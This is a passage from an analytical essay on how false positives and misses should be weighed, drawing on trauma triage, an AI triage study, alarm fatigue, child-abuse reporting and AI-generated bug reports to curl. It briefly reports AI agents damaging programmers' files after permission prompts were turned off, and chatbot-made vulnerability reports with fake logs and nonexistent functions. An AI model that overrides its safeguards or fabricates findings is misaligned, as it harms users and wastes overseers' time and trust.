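How much over-triage to accept also depends on what a health system will pay for better health. Pollard and colleagues compared nine triage tools in a model of English trauma care. If the health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY, the best tool catches only 28.4% of serious injuries. At £30,000, the best tool catches 87.5%. Both amounts are within the range that English decision-makers normally use, so a modest disagreement about the value of health can determine whether the best policy is very cautious or very lax.

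These results assume that only seriously injured people benefit from a trauma centre. If patients with moderate injuries benefit too, some of the apparent false positives are not errors. Pollard and colleagues tested the assumption that moderately injured patients gain a quarter of the benefit that seriously injured patients do. At £30,000, the best of the nine tools was then the most sensitive one, which sends nearly everyone to a trauma centre. At £20,000 the answer did not change. Newgard and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that trauma centres might also help less seriously injured people in ways that are hard to measure, such as by missing fewer diagnoses.

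There are also ways to reduce misses without lowering the threshold. *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012) modelled two ways to change how doctors decide whether to transfer a patient to a trauma centre. Making them more willing to transfer patients cost $104,975 per QALY, while making them better at recognising who met the guidelines cost $62,799.

### When many people are hurt at once

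All these costs are for a trauma centre that has room. After a bombing it may not, and the national guideline excludes mass-casualty events in which crews have to sort many people at once. The surgeon Erik Frykberg compared past terrorist attacks and found that those with more over-triage also had higher critical mortality (the share of critically injured people who died). The explanation he and others gave is that people wrongly labelled critical compete with the critically injured for the same staff and equipment. If so, a false positive can lead to another patient's death.

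Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a computer simulation to question the link between over-triage and mortality. Casualties went through triage and then occupied trauma bays, each with its own operating room, and critical patients' risk of death depended on how long they waited. More over-triage increased deaths in some scenarios, reduced them in others, and had a mixed effect in the rest. In every scenario, the ratio of critical patients to treatment capacity affected deaths more than over-triage did.

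Over-triage can rise while deaths fall because over-triage here means the share of people labelled critical who are not. For example, triage might label every critical casualty correctly and wrongly label half of the others as critical.

| Casualties | Truly critical | Labelled critical | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 82% |
| 200 | 20 | 110 | 82% |

The over-triage rate rises by the same amount from the first row to the second and third, so the rate alone does not distinguish those two situations. In the second, the hospital has half as many lives to save and slightly fewer people to treat as critical than in the first, so the critically injured should do better. In the third, 110 people instead of 60 compete for the same bays, so the critically injured should do worse.

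Frykberg and three other surgeons replied in a commentary also titled *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008), presenting data from 10 attacks between 1969 and 1995 and four between 2001 and 2007. They objected that casualties in the simulation arrived in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens. They also objected that it tied each trauma bay to an operating room, although few critical casualties need surgery, and that it used a triage method designed for the scene of an attack instead of the hospital entrance. They added that more people died in the simulation when there were more non-critical casualties.

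Hupert and colleagues accepted that last point but replied that the relationship was not a straight line and depended on the number of critical casualties per treatment bay. They argued that concentrating on over-triage could hide other causes of death.

The surgeons' data come from real attacks, but 14 events are too few to separate the effect of over-triage from other differences between the attacks. For example, an attack that overwhelms local hospitals may cause both hasty triage and more deaths. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that hospitals in recent urban attacks had coped better with over-triage, but could not identify why. Greater treatment capacity would explain this, which favours Hupert's view. The simulation can isolate one cause at a time, but only under simplified assumptions.

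Both sides agree that sending patients who don't need trauma care to an overloaded hospital can lead to deaths. F, the loss from a false positive, therefore depends on how busy the hospital is. A needless trip to a trauma centre with free beds costs money, while the same trip on the day of a bombing can do as much harm as a miss. An operator who measures F in an ordinary week will underestimate it for the days when the system is under most strain.

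Armstrong and colleagues also described hospital triage as a series of decisions in which staff correct earlier mistakes as the patient moves from one stage to the next. A single decision is unreliable even when an experienced doctor makes it. Trauma care can tolerate a high rate of over-triage partly because people keep re-examining the patients, so its targets are a poor precedent for an AI system whose decisions nobody checks.

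### How a harm score weighs the errors of AI triage

Hospitals also sort patients when they arrive at the emergency department, and researchers are testing AI for this task. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tests a system built on the language model DeepSeek-V3, using records from a hospital in Hong Kong. The system looks up the relevant parts of the local triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 past visits, then assigns the patient to one of five levels of urgency. The baseline is the same model without these lookups.

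They grouped the five levels into three bands and checked the answers for 236 patients against the consensus of senior nurses. The lookups reduced over-triage from 28.8% to 12.7% of patients, while under-triage stayed about the same, at 1.3% against 1.7%. So the system became better at distinguishing more urgent patients from less urgent ones, which is more useful than a change in how cautious it is.

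Wong and Wong also knew what happened later to 226 patients, and they combined both kinds of error in a harm index. The index assigns 5 points for sending a patient with a life-threatening condition to the non-urgent queue, 2 for sending one with an urgent condition there, and 1 for treating a low-risk patient as urgent. The system scored 13.7 points per 100 patients, compared with 19.5 for the nurses who had originally triaged the patients and 20.3 for the baseline.

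No life-threatening case went to the non-urgent queue, so the 5-point penalty never applied and the result depends on the other two weights. Readers can use the published counts to try different values for those weights.

| | AI with lookups | Nurses | Baseline AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients sent to the non-urgent queue | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Low-risk patients treated as urgent | 19 | 18 | 30 |
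| Harm per 100 patients if a miss counts 1 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Harm per 100 patients if a miss counts 2, as published | 13.7 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Harm per 100 patients if a miss counts 10 | 35.0 | 65.5 | 48.7 |

The system with lookups has the lowest score in every row. The nurses do slightly better than the baseline at the published weight, which counts a miss twice as much as an over-triaged patient. If a miss counts more than 2.4 times as much, the baseline does better than the nurses, even though neither has changed any decisions.

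Two is a low weight for a miss. By Elkan's threshold, it means a patient should count as urgent only if the chance of an urgent condition is above one in three. At this hospital, urgent patients typically wait about half an hour and non-urgent ones about four hours. Many doctors would probably not leave someone with a 30% chance of an urgent condition waiting for four hours. A weight of 10 lowers the threshold to 9%.

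The index also gives no points for a common kind of over-triage, putting an urgent patient in the immediate band. From the published figures, the system did this to 43 patients, the nurses to 34 and the baseline to 69. If each of these errors scored 1 point, the totals would be 32.7 per 100 patients for the system, 34.5 for the nurses and 50.9 for the baseline. The system's lead over the nurses would nearly disappear, and it was not statistically significant even on the published index. The study also came from one hospital and used past records, so the system's answers affected nobody's care.

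Wong and Wong propose that a nurse still assign each category, while the system alerts a senior nurse to safety-relevant disagreements, such as a patient whose condition the first nurse may have underrated. The senior nurse can then confirm the category or raise it. That could catch some of the 13 urgent patients whom the nurses sent to the non-urgent queue. However, it would not correct the 18 cases in which the nurses treated low-risk patients as urgent, and each mistaken alert that the senior nurse accepted would add another.

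## How false alarms weaken the response to true ones

A senior nurse who receives many mistaken alerts from a triage system may begin to dismiss the correct ones too. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hospital staff usually call it alarm fatigue, a term that also covers weariness from the number of alarms, true or false.

Without review, a system sends all of its alarms, including false ones, straight to the people who have to act on them. After repeatedly interrupting their work and finding nothing wrong, they respond more slowly or to fewer alarms. A true alarm often sounds just like a false one, so they also delay or skip the response to some of the true ones. In Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren has gone off falsely many times, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore".

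In the cry-wolf effect, false positives cause misses because people who have seen many false alarms respond less to true ones. The cost of a false positive should therefore include part of the cost of a miss, but the argument for removing review counts the two costs separately.

### When a more sensitive system does worse

The system in the first section's table flags 95 of the 100 real cases, but only 16% of its alarms are correct. If people respond to alarms in proportion to how often the alarms are correct, they will act on 16% of the true ones, or about 15 real cases, and ignore the other 80 that the system detected.

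A stricter system might flag only 80 real cases, but with a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would raise only about 50 false alarms. 62% of its alarms would be correct, and about 49 real cases would get a response. The last column of the table shows the first system with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time and removes false alarms before anyone else hears them.

| | Sensitive system | Stricter system | Sensitive system with review |
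|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms that reach people | 95 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms that reach people | 495 | 50 | 25 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 62% | 78% |
| Real cases that get a response | 15 | 49 | 71 |
| Real cases that get no response | 85 | 51 | 29 |

The reviewer wrongly cancels about five true alarms but still raises the number of real cases that get a response from 15 to 71. Even a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time would raise it to about 21. (The reviewer has to check 590 mostly false alarms, so approval fatigue could bring accuracy down to that level or lower.)

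The weaker response to real cases raises F, the cost of a false positive in the break-even calculation. One more false alarm from the sensitive system lowers the expected number of real cases that get a response by 0.026. If a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, that adds 2.6 reviews to F. This increase alone exceeds the break-even of about 1.4 reviews in the earlier worked example, so it would justify a check.

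An operator who measures only the effect of one more false alarm will still underestimate the total damage. The 495 false alarms together prevented about 80 responses to real cases, an average of 0.16 each, which is six times the effect of the last one. The early false alarms do most of the harm, because once people ignore most alarms, another false one makes little difference.

All these figures depend on the response rule, which is a simplifying assumption. If people responded to 62% of the stricter system's alarms, they would have to respond to more than 52% of the sensitive system's alarms for the sensitive system to do better.

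### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Laboratory experiments partly support the rule. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

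*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students, covering a wider range of alarm reliability. The students operated a simulated chemical plant and did mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers of product as faulty. In the first experiment, 56 students knew how reliable the system was but could not check individual alarms. With practice, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were correct.

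Individual responses varied widely around these averages. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. If everyone ignored alarms that were usually wrong and responded to alarms that were usually right, they would ignore every alarm from the sensitive system in the table and respond to all 80 real cases flagged by the stricter one.

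Ignoring unreliable alarms made sense for these students because they lost two points for either a needless response or a missed fault. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm may set the system's threshold at 1%, but the people who hear the alarms have their own work to do and may weigh the two errors differently.

In the second experiment, students could look up data that showed whether an alarm was correct. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment made little difference. But in the fourth, which gave students an extra task, those with the least reliable alarms again ignored most of them. An easy check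 can therefore prevent the cry-wolf effect, but only if people have time to do it.

### Tornado warnings

Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, officially defined as warnings with no tornado in the warned area during the warning period. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regional differences in the share of false alarms to study casualties from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

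Simmons and Sutter also compared the harm from false alarms with the benefit of longer warning times and found the two effects about equal. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. The stricter system has a much smaller advantage here than in the table, but extra caution doesn't help either, even though a false warning does far less harm than a death.

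The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that forecasters had later raised their threshold for warnings, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 households what they had done during 17 recent weather events, because casualty figures cannot show whether people ignored the warnings. People in counties with a larger share of false warnings were less likely to take shelter or any other protective action. The published model implies that the odds of acting fell by about 18% for each 10-percentage-point increase in that share.

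The same survey makes the result harder to explain. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they took protective action. People may adjust their behaviour without keeping count, or counties with many false warnings may differ in a way that the model did not capture. The survey also had a response rate of only 11%.

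Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Trainor and colleagues also cite earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no effect.

These results may conflict because the public and forecasters define a false alarm differently. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, while 35% described it as a warning issued without good reason. A family that sees a funnel cloud pass overhead may well think the warning was justified, even if it is officially recorded as false. The near miss could even make them take the next warning more seriously.

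People can also check a tornado warning by looking at the sky or turning on the television, just as the students in the second plant experiment could look up the data. Forecasters can explain what happened, and UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent because this can reduce scepticism about the message and its source. An AI system that sends an unexplained alarm about something people cannot see for themselves lacks these advantages.

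A system that is stricter about issuing warnings can also lose trust, because people remember the tornadoes it missed. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and missed events to trust in the National Weather Service, and that trust to how people said they would respond to a future warning.

### Alarms in a children's hospital

Monitors that track patients' heart rate, breathing and oxygen produce far more false alarms than tornado forecasters do. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) is based on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. The study counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0%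 on a general ward.

They then measured how long a nurse outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
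| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The figures in the table come from a statistical model. In the ward's raw data, the main difference was in the longest delays. The median response time after 80 or more nonactionable alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than after 0 to 29. But the slowest quarter of responses took about 58 minutes or longer after 80 or more alarms, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after 0 to 29.

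The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses and patients. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may respond slowly because the shift is busy or because the nurse already knows the patient is stable.

A larger study at the same hospital made such adjustments and no longer found the effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

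The nurses were often slow, with an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes, but they were slow selectively. They reached patients with alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. They also responded about twice as fast if the same patient had previously had an alarm that needed intervention. For the actionable alarms, the average response time was under one minute, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

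Under the proportional rule, nurses would have responded to about one alarm in 235 and missed nearly all the emergencies. They did far better because they could distinguish between alarms. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that the nurses judged intuitively which alarms were likely to be life-threatening. The type of alarm, the patient's diagnosis and the patient's recent history can all inform these judgements.

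The follow-up study doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect that builds up more slowly. All the nurses worked on a unit where more than 99% of alarms needed no action, so the alarms of the previous two hours may have added little to what they had already learned. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. The difference could reflect a habit acquired over years, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising alarms that can wait.

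### Alerts that clinicians override

Doctors and pharmacists dismiss most of the software alerts they receive about prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites a median override rate of 87% for warnings about drug interactions, with a range of 49% to 96% between health systems. At one large medical centre it describes, the software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four worth reading. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

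An override doesn't prove that a clinician was tired or careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that the alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have had a good reason to disagree. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined a warning about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, but in 650 of those cases they explained that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient, which are sensible responses if they followed through.

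Clinicians may override repeated alerts for good reason, not only from fatigue. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), each additional alert made an override more likely. But the software also produced alerts for refills, so clinicians often saw a warning about a painkiller that the patient was already taking without trouble. Even justified overrides can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who repeatedly dismiss false alerts may come to dismiss true ones automatically.

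How an alert works can matter more than how many alerts there are. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54.2%, but reminders stopped only 1%. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts (52,146). Many of the prescriptions they flagged may have been fine, because reminders are meant for low-risk problems, but an operator cannot count reminders as a safeguard if clinicians disregard nearly all of them.

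### When true alarms also lose their effect

People can also tire of alarms that are mostly right. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. In the first months of the war, people moved quickly towards shelter after an alert, but by the summer they moved much less.

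The response to alerts was weakest where people had recently spent long periods under alert, which suggests that it declined because of exhaustion rather than lost trust. False alarms did not explain the decline, because the response also weakened where alerts were more reliable. Nor did a shift to sheltering underground or at home. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties, and that a sustained response would have prevented another 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months.

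The 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, which killed 137 people, provide weaker evidence of the same effect. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, analysed data from 580,000 phones. Within 90 minutes of the first alert, the number of phones connected in the warned areas fell by 80%. The first alert of the next day had no visible overall effect, but by then residents may have known from experience whether the fire threatened their own street.

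False alarms can weaken the response both by making alarms less believable and by adding to their number. The sensitive system in the example raises 590 alarms and the stricter one about 130, which gives the stricter system a further advantage that the proportional rule leaves out. Because the number of alarms matters too, an operator cannot solve the whole problem by making them more accurate. In Ukraine, the response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent special nationwide warnings about Russian operations, so reminding people of the danger may restore some of the lost response.

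### When nobody has to believe the alarm

False alarms weaken the response to true ones only if a person can ignore the alarm. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the command does not run, whether or not the user trusts the classifier. A false positive still hinders the user's work, but it doesn't make the next correct block less effective. The argument for removing human review is therefore stronger for a system that blocks actions than for one that only warns about them.

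Manzey and colleagues similarly recommend automating the response when people cannot check alarms and more than half are correct, because people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. If fewer than half are correct and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, they recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots are already required to follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend.

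A system that seems to act alone may still depend on someone further along trusting it. A smartwatch can call for an ambulance without its wearer's help, but a dispatcher still has to send one. If most automatic calls are false, dispatchers may give them lower priority than calls from people or ask for confirmation first. London Fire Brigade's daytime phone check is one such request for confirmation, and the delay it causes when there is a real fire is partly a result of earlier false alarms.

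People can also switch off a system that acts wrongly too often. Some programmers whose AI agents damaged their files had previously turned off the permission prompts. If an automatic blocker stops too much legitimate work, its owner could turn it off too, and lose the correct blocks as well.

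## How false positives use up staff and stocks

Even people who trust every alarm can run out of time to answer them. A police unit or a team of programmers can handle only so many cases a day, and a false positive takes up time needed for a real case. The harm depends on how busy the responders already are, as it does with needless trips to a trauma centre.

### A queue with little slack

Suppose a team can handle 100 cases a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a case spends in the system, including both waiting and handling, is:

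average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 cases a day, the average delay is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour working day. With 95 cases, it is 1/5 of a day, or 96 minutes. So 19% more cases make the delay four times as long. Even if all 15 extra cases are false positives, the real cases still wait four times as long, because nobody knows which cases are real until somebody has handled them.

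The last column of the table shows the total extra time that real cases spend in the system when one more false positive arrives each day, assuming ten of the daily cases are real.

| Cases per day | Average time in the system | Extra delay to the ten real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.03 days |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 0.11 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 0.5 days |
| 98 | 0.5 days | 5 days |

F, the cost of a false positive, should include this delay. If delaying a real case by a day counts as much as 20 reviews, one more false positive adds about half a review to F at 80 cases a day, and 10 reviews at 95. The break-even in the earlier worked example was about 1.4 reviews. A system whose error rate stays the same could therefore need a reviewer in a busy month but not in a quiet one.

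In the model, cases arrive at random around a steady average, handling times also vary at random, and one team takes the cases in order and never gives up on any. The model overstates the harm where staff can spot urgent cases and take them first, and understates it where cases arrive in bursts. In May 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 18 security reports within 24 hours on a public holiday (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* email, May 18, 2026). Two years earlier, that many reports would have taken two months to arrive.

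The formula no longer applies when cases arrive faster than the team can handle them. A team that can handle 100 cases a day but receives 105 falls behind by five a day, so after 100 days a new case joins a queue of about 500.

### Automated reports of child abuse

American technology companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. The public sent about 170,000 of them and companies sent the rest. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the total.

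Software does much of the detection. Google, for example, turns each abusive file its staff have identified into a hash, a short code that serves as a digital fingerprint, and compares new uploads with its list of hashes. Sometimes an employee opens a matching file before Google reports it, and sometimes the software sends the report by itself. The familiar argument for automatic reporting is that a miss may leave a child with an abuser, while a useless report takes a few minutes of somebody's time.

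In February 2026, Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified before a jury in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta about how useless reports had affected the police (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). She had written to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with law enforcement. At that time, about two thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units were declining Meta's tips because the quality had fallen so far. A unit that declines a company's tips also loses the good ones, so the false and useless reports led directly to misses.

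As examples of bad reports, McNulty said that Meta had repeatedly reported viral images and memes. It had also reported hacked accounts, and because those reports identified only the original owner, they led investigators to dead ends. She said NCMEC had seen improvement over roughly the past two years, so the two-thirds figure describes 2023, not the present. Her testimony is good evidence about the harm bad reports do, but it doesn't separate tips that software sent alone from those a person had checked, so it is weak evidence about how many bad reports a reviewer would have stopped.

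### False reports and incomplete ones

Investigators may call all of these reports junk, but the faults differ, and so do the remedies.

| Problem with the report | Is the detection correct? | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The file does not show abuse | No | Looking at the file |
| A viral image that police have seen many times | Often | Matching it with earlier reports |
| The account was hacked | Yes, but it points to the wrong person | Checking who was using the account |
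| No location or suspect | Often | Adding details that the company holds |
| Nobody at the company has opened the file | Usually | Opening it before sending |

NCMEC's figures cannot show how common false positives in the strict sense are, because NCMEC sorts reports by how useful they are to police, not by whether they are correct. In 2025 it labelled more than 4.5 million reports "informational", meaning that they lacked important details or concerned viral images. More than 10% of the reports from companies contained too little information to determine where the offence took place.

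In the most extreme case, Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that police could act on none of them. The detections may all have been correct, so an operator who measured only the false positive rate could record them all as successes.

(These reports also inflate NCMEC's count of reports connected with generative AI, which was 1.5 million in 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons, so the count does not show how many tips an AI system wrote.)

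Meta and other companies can answer that federal law leaves them little choice. They must report any "apparent" abuse material they find, and in *United States v. Lowers* (2026) the Fourth Circuit read that word to include images that only appear to show abuse. A company risks breaking the law if it doesn't report a borderline file and loses almost nothing if it does. The law also affects the number of reports. After Congress extended the duty to cover the online enticement and sex trafficking of children, reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of sex trafficking rose by 323%.

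That is a good explanation for the number of reports but not for the missing details. In cross-examination, McNulty said that the law requires companies to report but lets them choose what to put in a report. The law therefore allowed Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI to send better reports in 2025, but NCMEC says that most of their reports that year lacked a usable location. It says they sent much better ones in early 2026, after it had found the problem.

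### The warrant that a quick look would have saved

When a company skips human review and only software has examined a file, the police may need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies, so the police can look without a warrant at what a company's employee has already seen.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a warrant is required when a file exactly matches one that a company employee has seen before. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits do not require one. The Ninth Circuit does, reasoning in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so an employee who looked at a copy in somebody else's account has not looked at this user's file. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in 2024, adding that a match may well justify a warrant but does not replace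 one. The Fourth Circuit joined them in March 2026.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) left the question open in July but describes the extra work. Google's software had sent 19 reports about one user, covering about 220 files, and no person at Google had viewed any of them. A detective in Washington opened three or four videos, confirmed what they showed, and drafted a warrant application for the user's whole account. A prosecutor then told him to set it aside and apply for a warrant to open the files he already had. The magistrate judge refused to sign that warrant because he thought it unnecessary. After that refusal, the detective viewed the remaining files and returned to his original plan.

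In the Fourth Circuit's case, Google's staff had opened 31 of 156 files. The detective opened at least three of the other 125, which made the search unlawful. She could probably have avoided the problem by choosing from the 31. Both courts admitted the evidence for other reasons, so neither defendant went free and the harm was lost time. NCMEC applies a similar rule to itself. In January 2024 its vice-president Staca Shehan told the Guardian that it cannot open a file unless the company has indicated that somebody there viewed it. According to the same report, reproduced in Tech Oversight's *New Meta System Slows Law Enforcement Efforts to Find, Help Victimized Children* (2024), the delay from a warrant is days or even weeks.

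Suppose opening a file takes a company's employee one minute, and a warrant takes police, prosecutors and a judge four hours in total. Opening files then saves time overall if it avoids a warrant in more than one report in 240, even if the employee never finds an error. About 9% of the reports in 2025 concerned the United States. If American police needed a warrant for one in 20 of those, that would be about one report in 222, which is above the threshold.

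The break-even formula in the earlier section misses this benefit because it counts only the errors a review prevents. But R is also higher here than a minute's pay, since looking at such images all day is distressing. NCMEC uses hash matching partly to spare its staff from viewing the same files repeatedly. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

### Bug reports at the curl project

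A small team maintains curl, a program that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and services. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. The payments were a success at first, but then people began asking chatbots to find flaws and sending in whatever the chatbots produced.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of a supposed flaw in how curl handles a web protocol. The report included a demonstration and a log from a debugging tool, but the log was fake and the function named as the cause did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, estimated that one report in six had once described a real security flaw, and that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

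Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog. The team therefore spent 9 to 72 hours for each real flaw when one in six reports was valid, and 30 to 240 hours when one in 20 was. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could use up all their time for the week.

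Stenberg tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, and within a few months the invented reports had almost disappeared.

Ending the rewards may not have been the reason. Posts in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives* cite figures from HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports, showing that other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase over the same year. Money alone therefore cannot explain curl's flood. The AI tools had also improved. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), almost every report involved AI and false ones were no longer a problem.

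But the volume of reports kept growing, even after better accuracy had removed the false ones. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (daniel.haxx.se, *The pressure*, 2026). For several days in October it received about ten a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* email, October 24, 2026). By then Stenberg was describing the key maintainers as overloaded.

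One delivery in November shows how much depends on what counts as an error. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source software for security flaws, and curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first email contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
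| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner labelled its reports as vulnerabilities. Of these reports, 91% described real bugs, but only 11% described actual vulnerabilities. The label matters because a vulnerability goes to the front of the queue and requires a public advisory, while an ordinary bug can wait. If the maintainers had followed the one completely wrong report, they would have replaced correct code with a version containing the flaw it described.

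The curl team still has to read the reports. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of November 14, 2026 mentions that Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. As of May, the last such flaw dated from October 2023. Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI system found it leaves users exposed.

### When somebody wants a false alarm

Past error rates no longer predict future ones once somebody gains from causing false positives. The curl project's rewards for bug reports gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to a project notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

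In the first section's example, a system with 95% specificity raises 495 false alarms in 9,900 harmless cases. If an opponent finds one kind of harmless case that always triggers an alarm and sends 5,000 of them, the system raises 5,495 false alarms, 11 times as many. Its specificity on ordinary cases is still 95%, so a test on last year's data would not have revealed the problem.

The threat from an opponent depends on how much it costs them to provoke an alarm compared with how much it costs the defender to deal with one. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security products. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, or about 400 times as much as the scan. The company has an interest in a dramatic figure, but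 even a tenth of that ratio would let one person with a small budget occupy a whole team.

In air defence, false positives also use up ammunition. Russia has sent cheap unarmed decoy drones along with armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine, partly so that the defenders waste ammunition on them. A team that loses a day to false reports can start again the next day, but a fired interceptor missile has to be replaced, which can take a long time.

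Suppose a defender has 100 interceptors to last the week, each certain to hit, and 80 armed missiles are coming. The defender can fire at 20 decoys and lose only the price of the interceptors. If the decoys come first, every shot at a decoy after the 20th lets an armed missile through later, so each of those false positives does as much harm as a miss.

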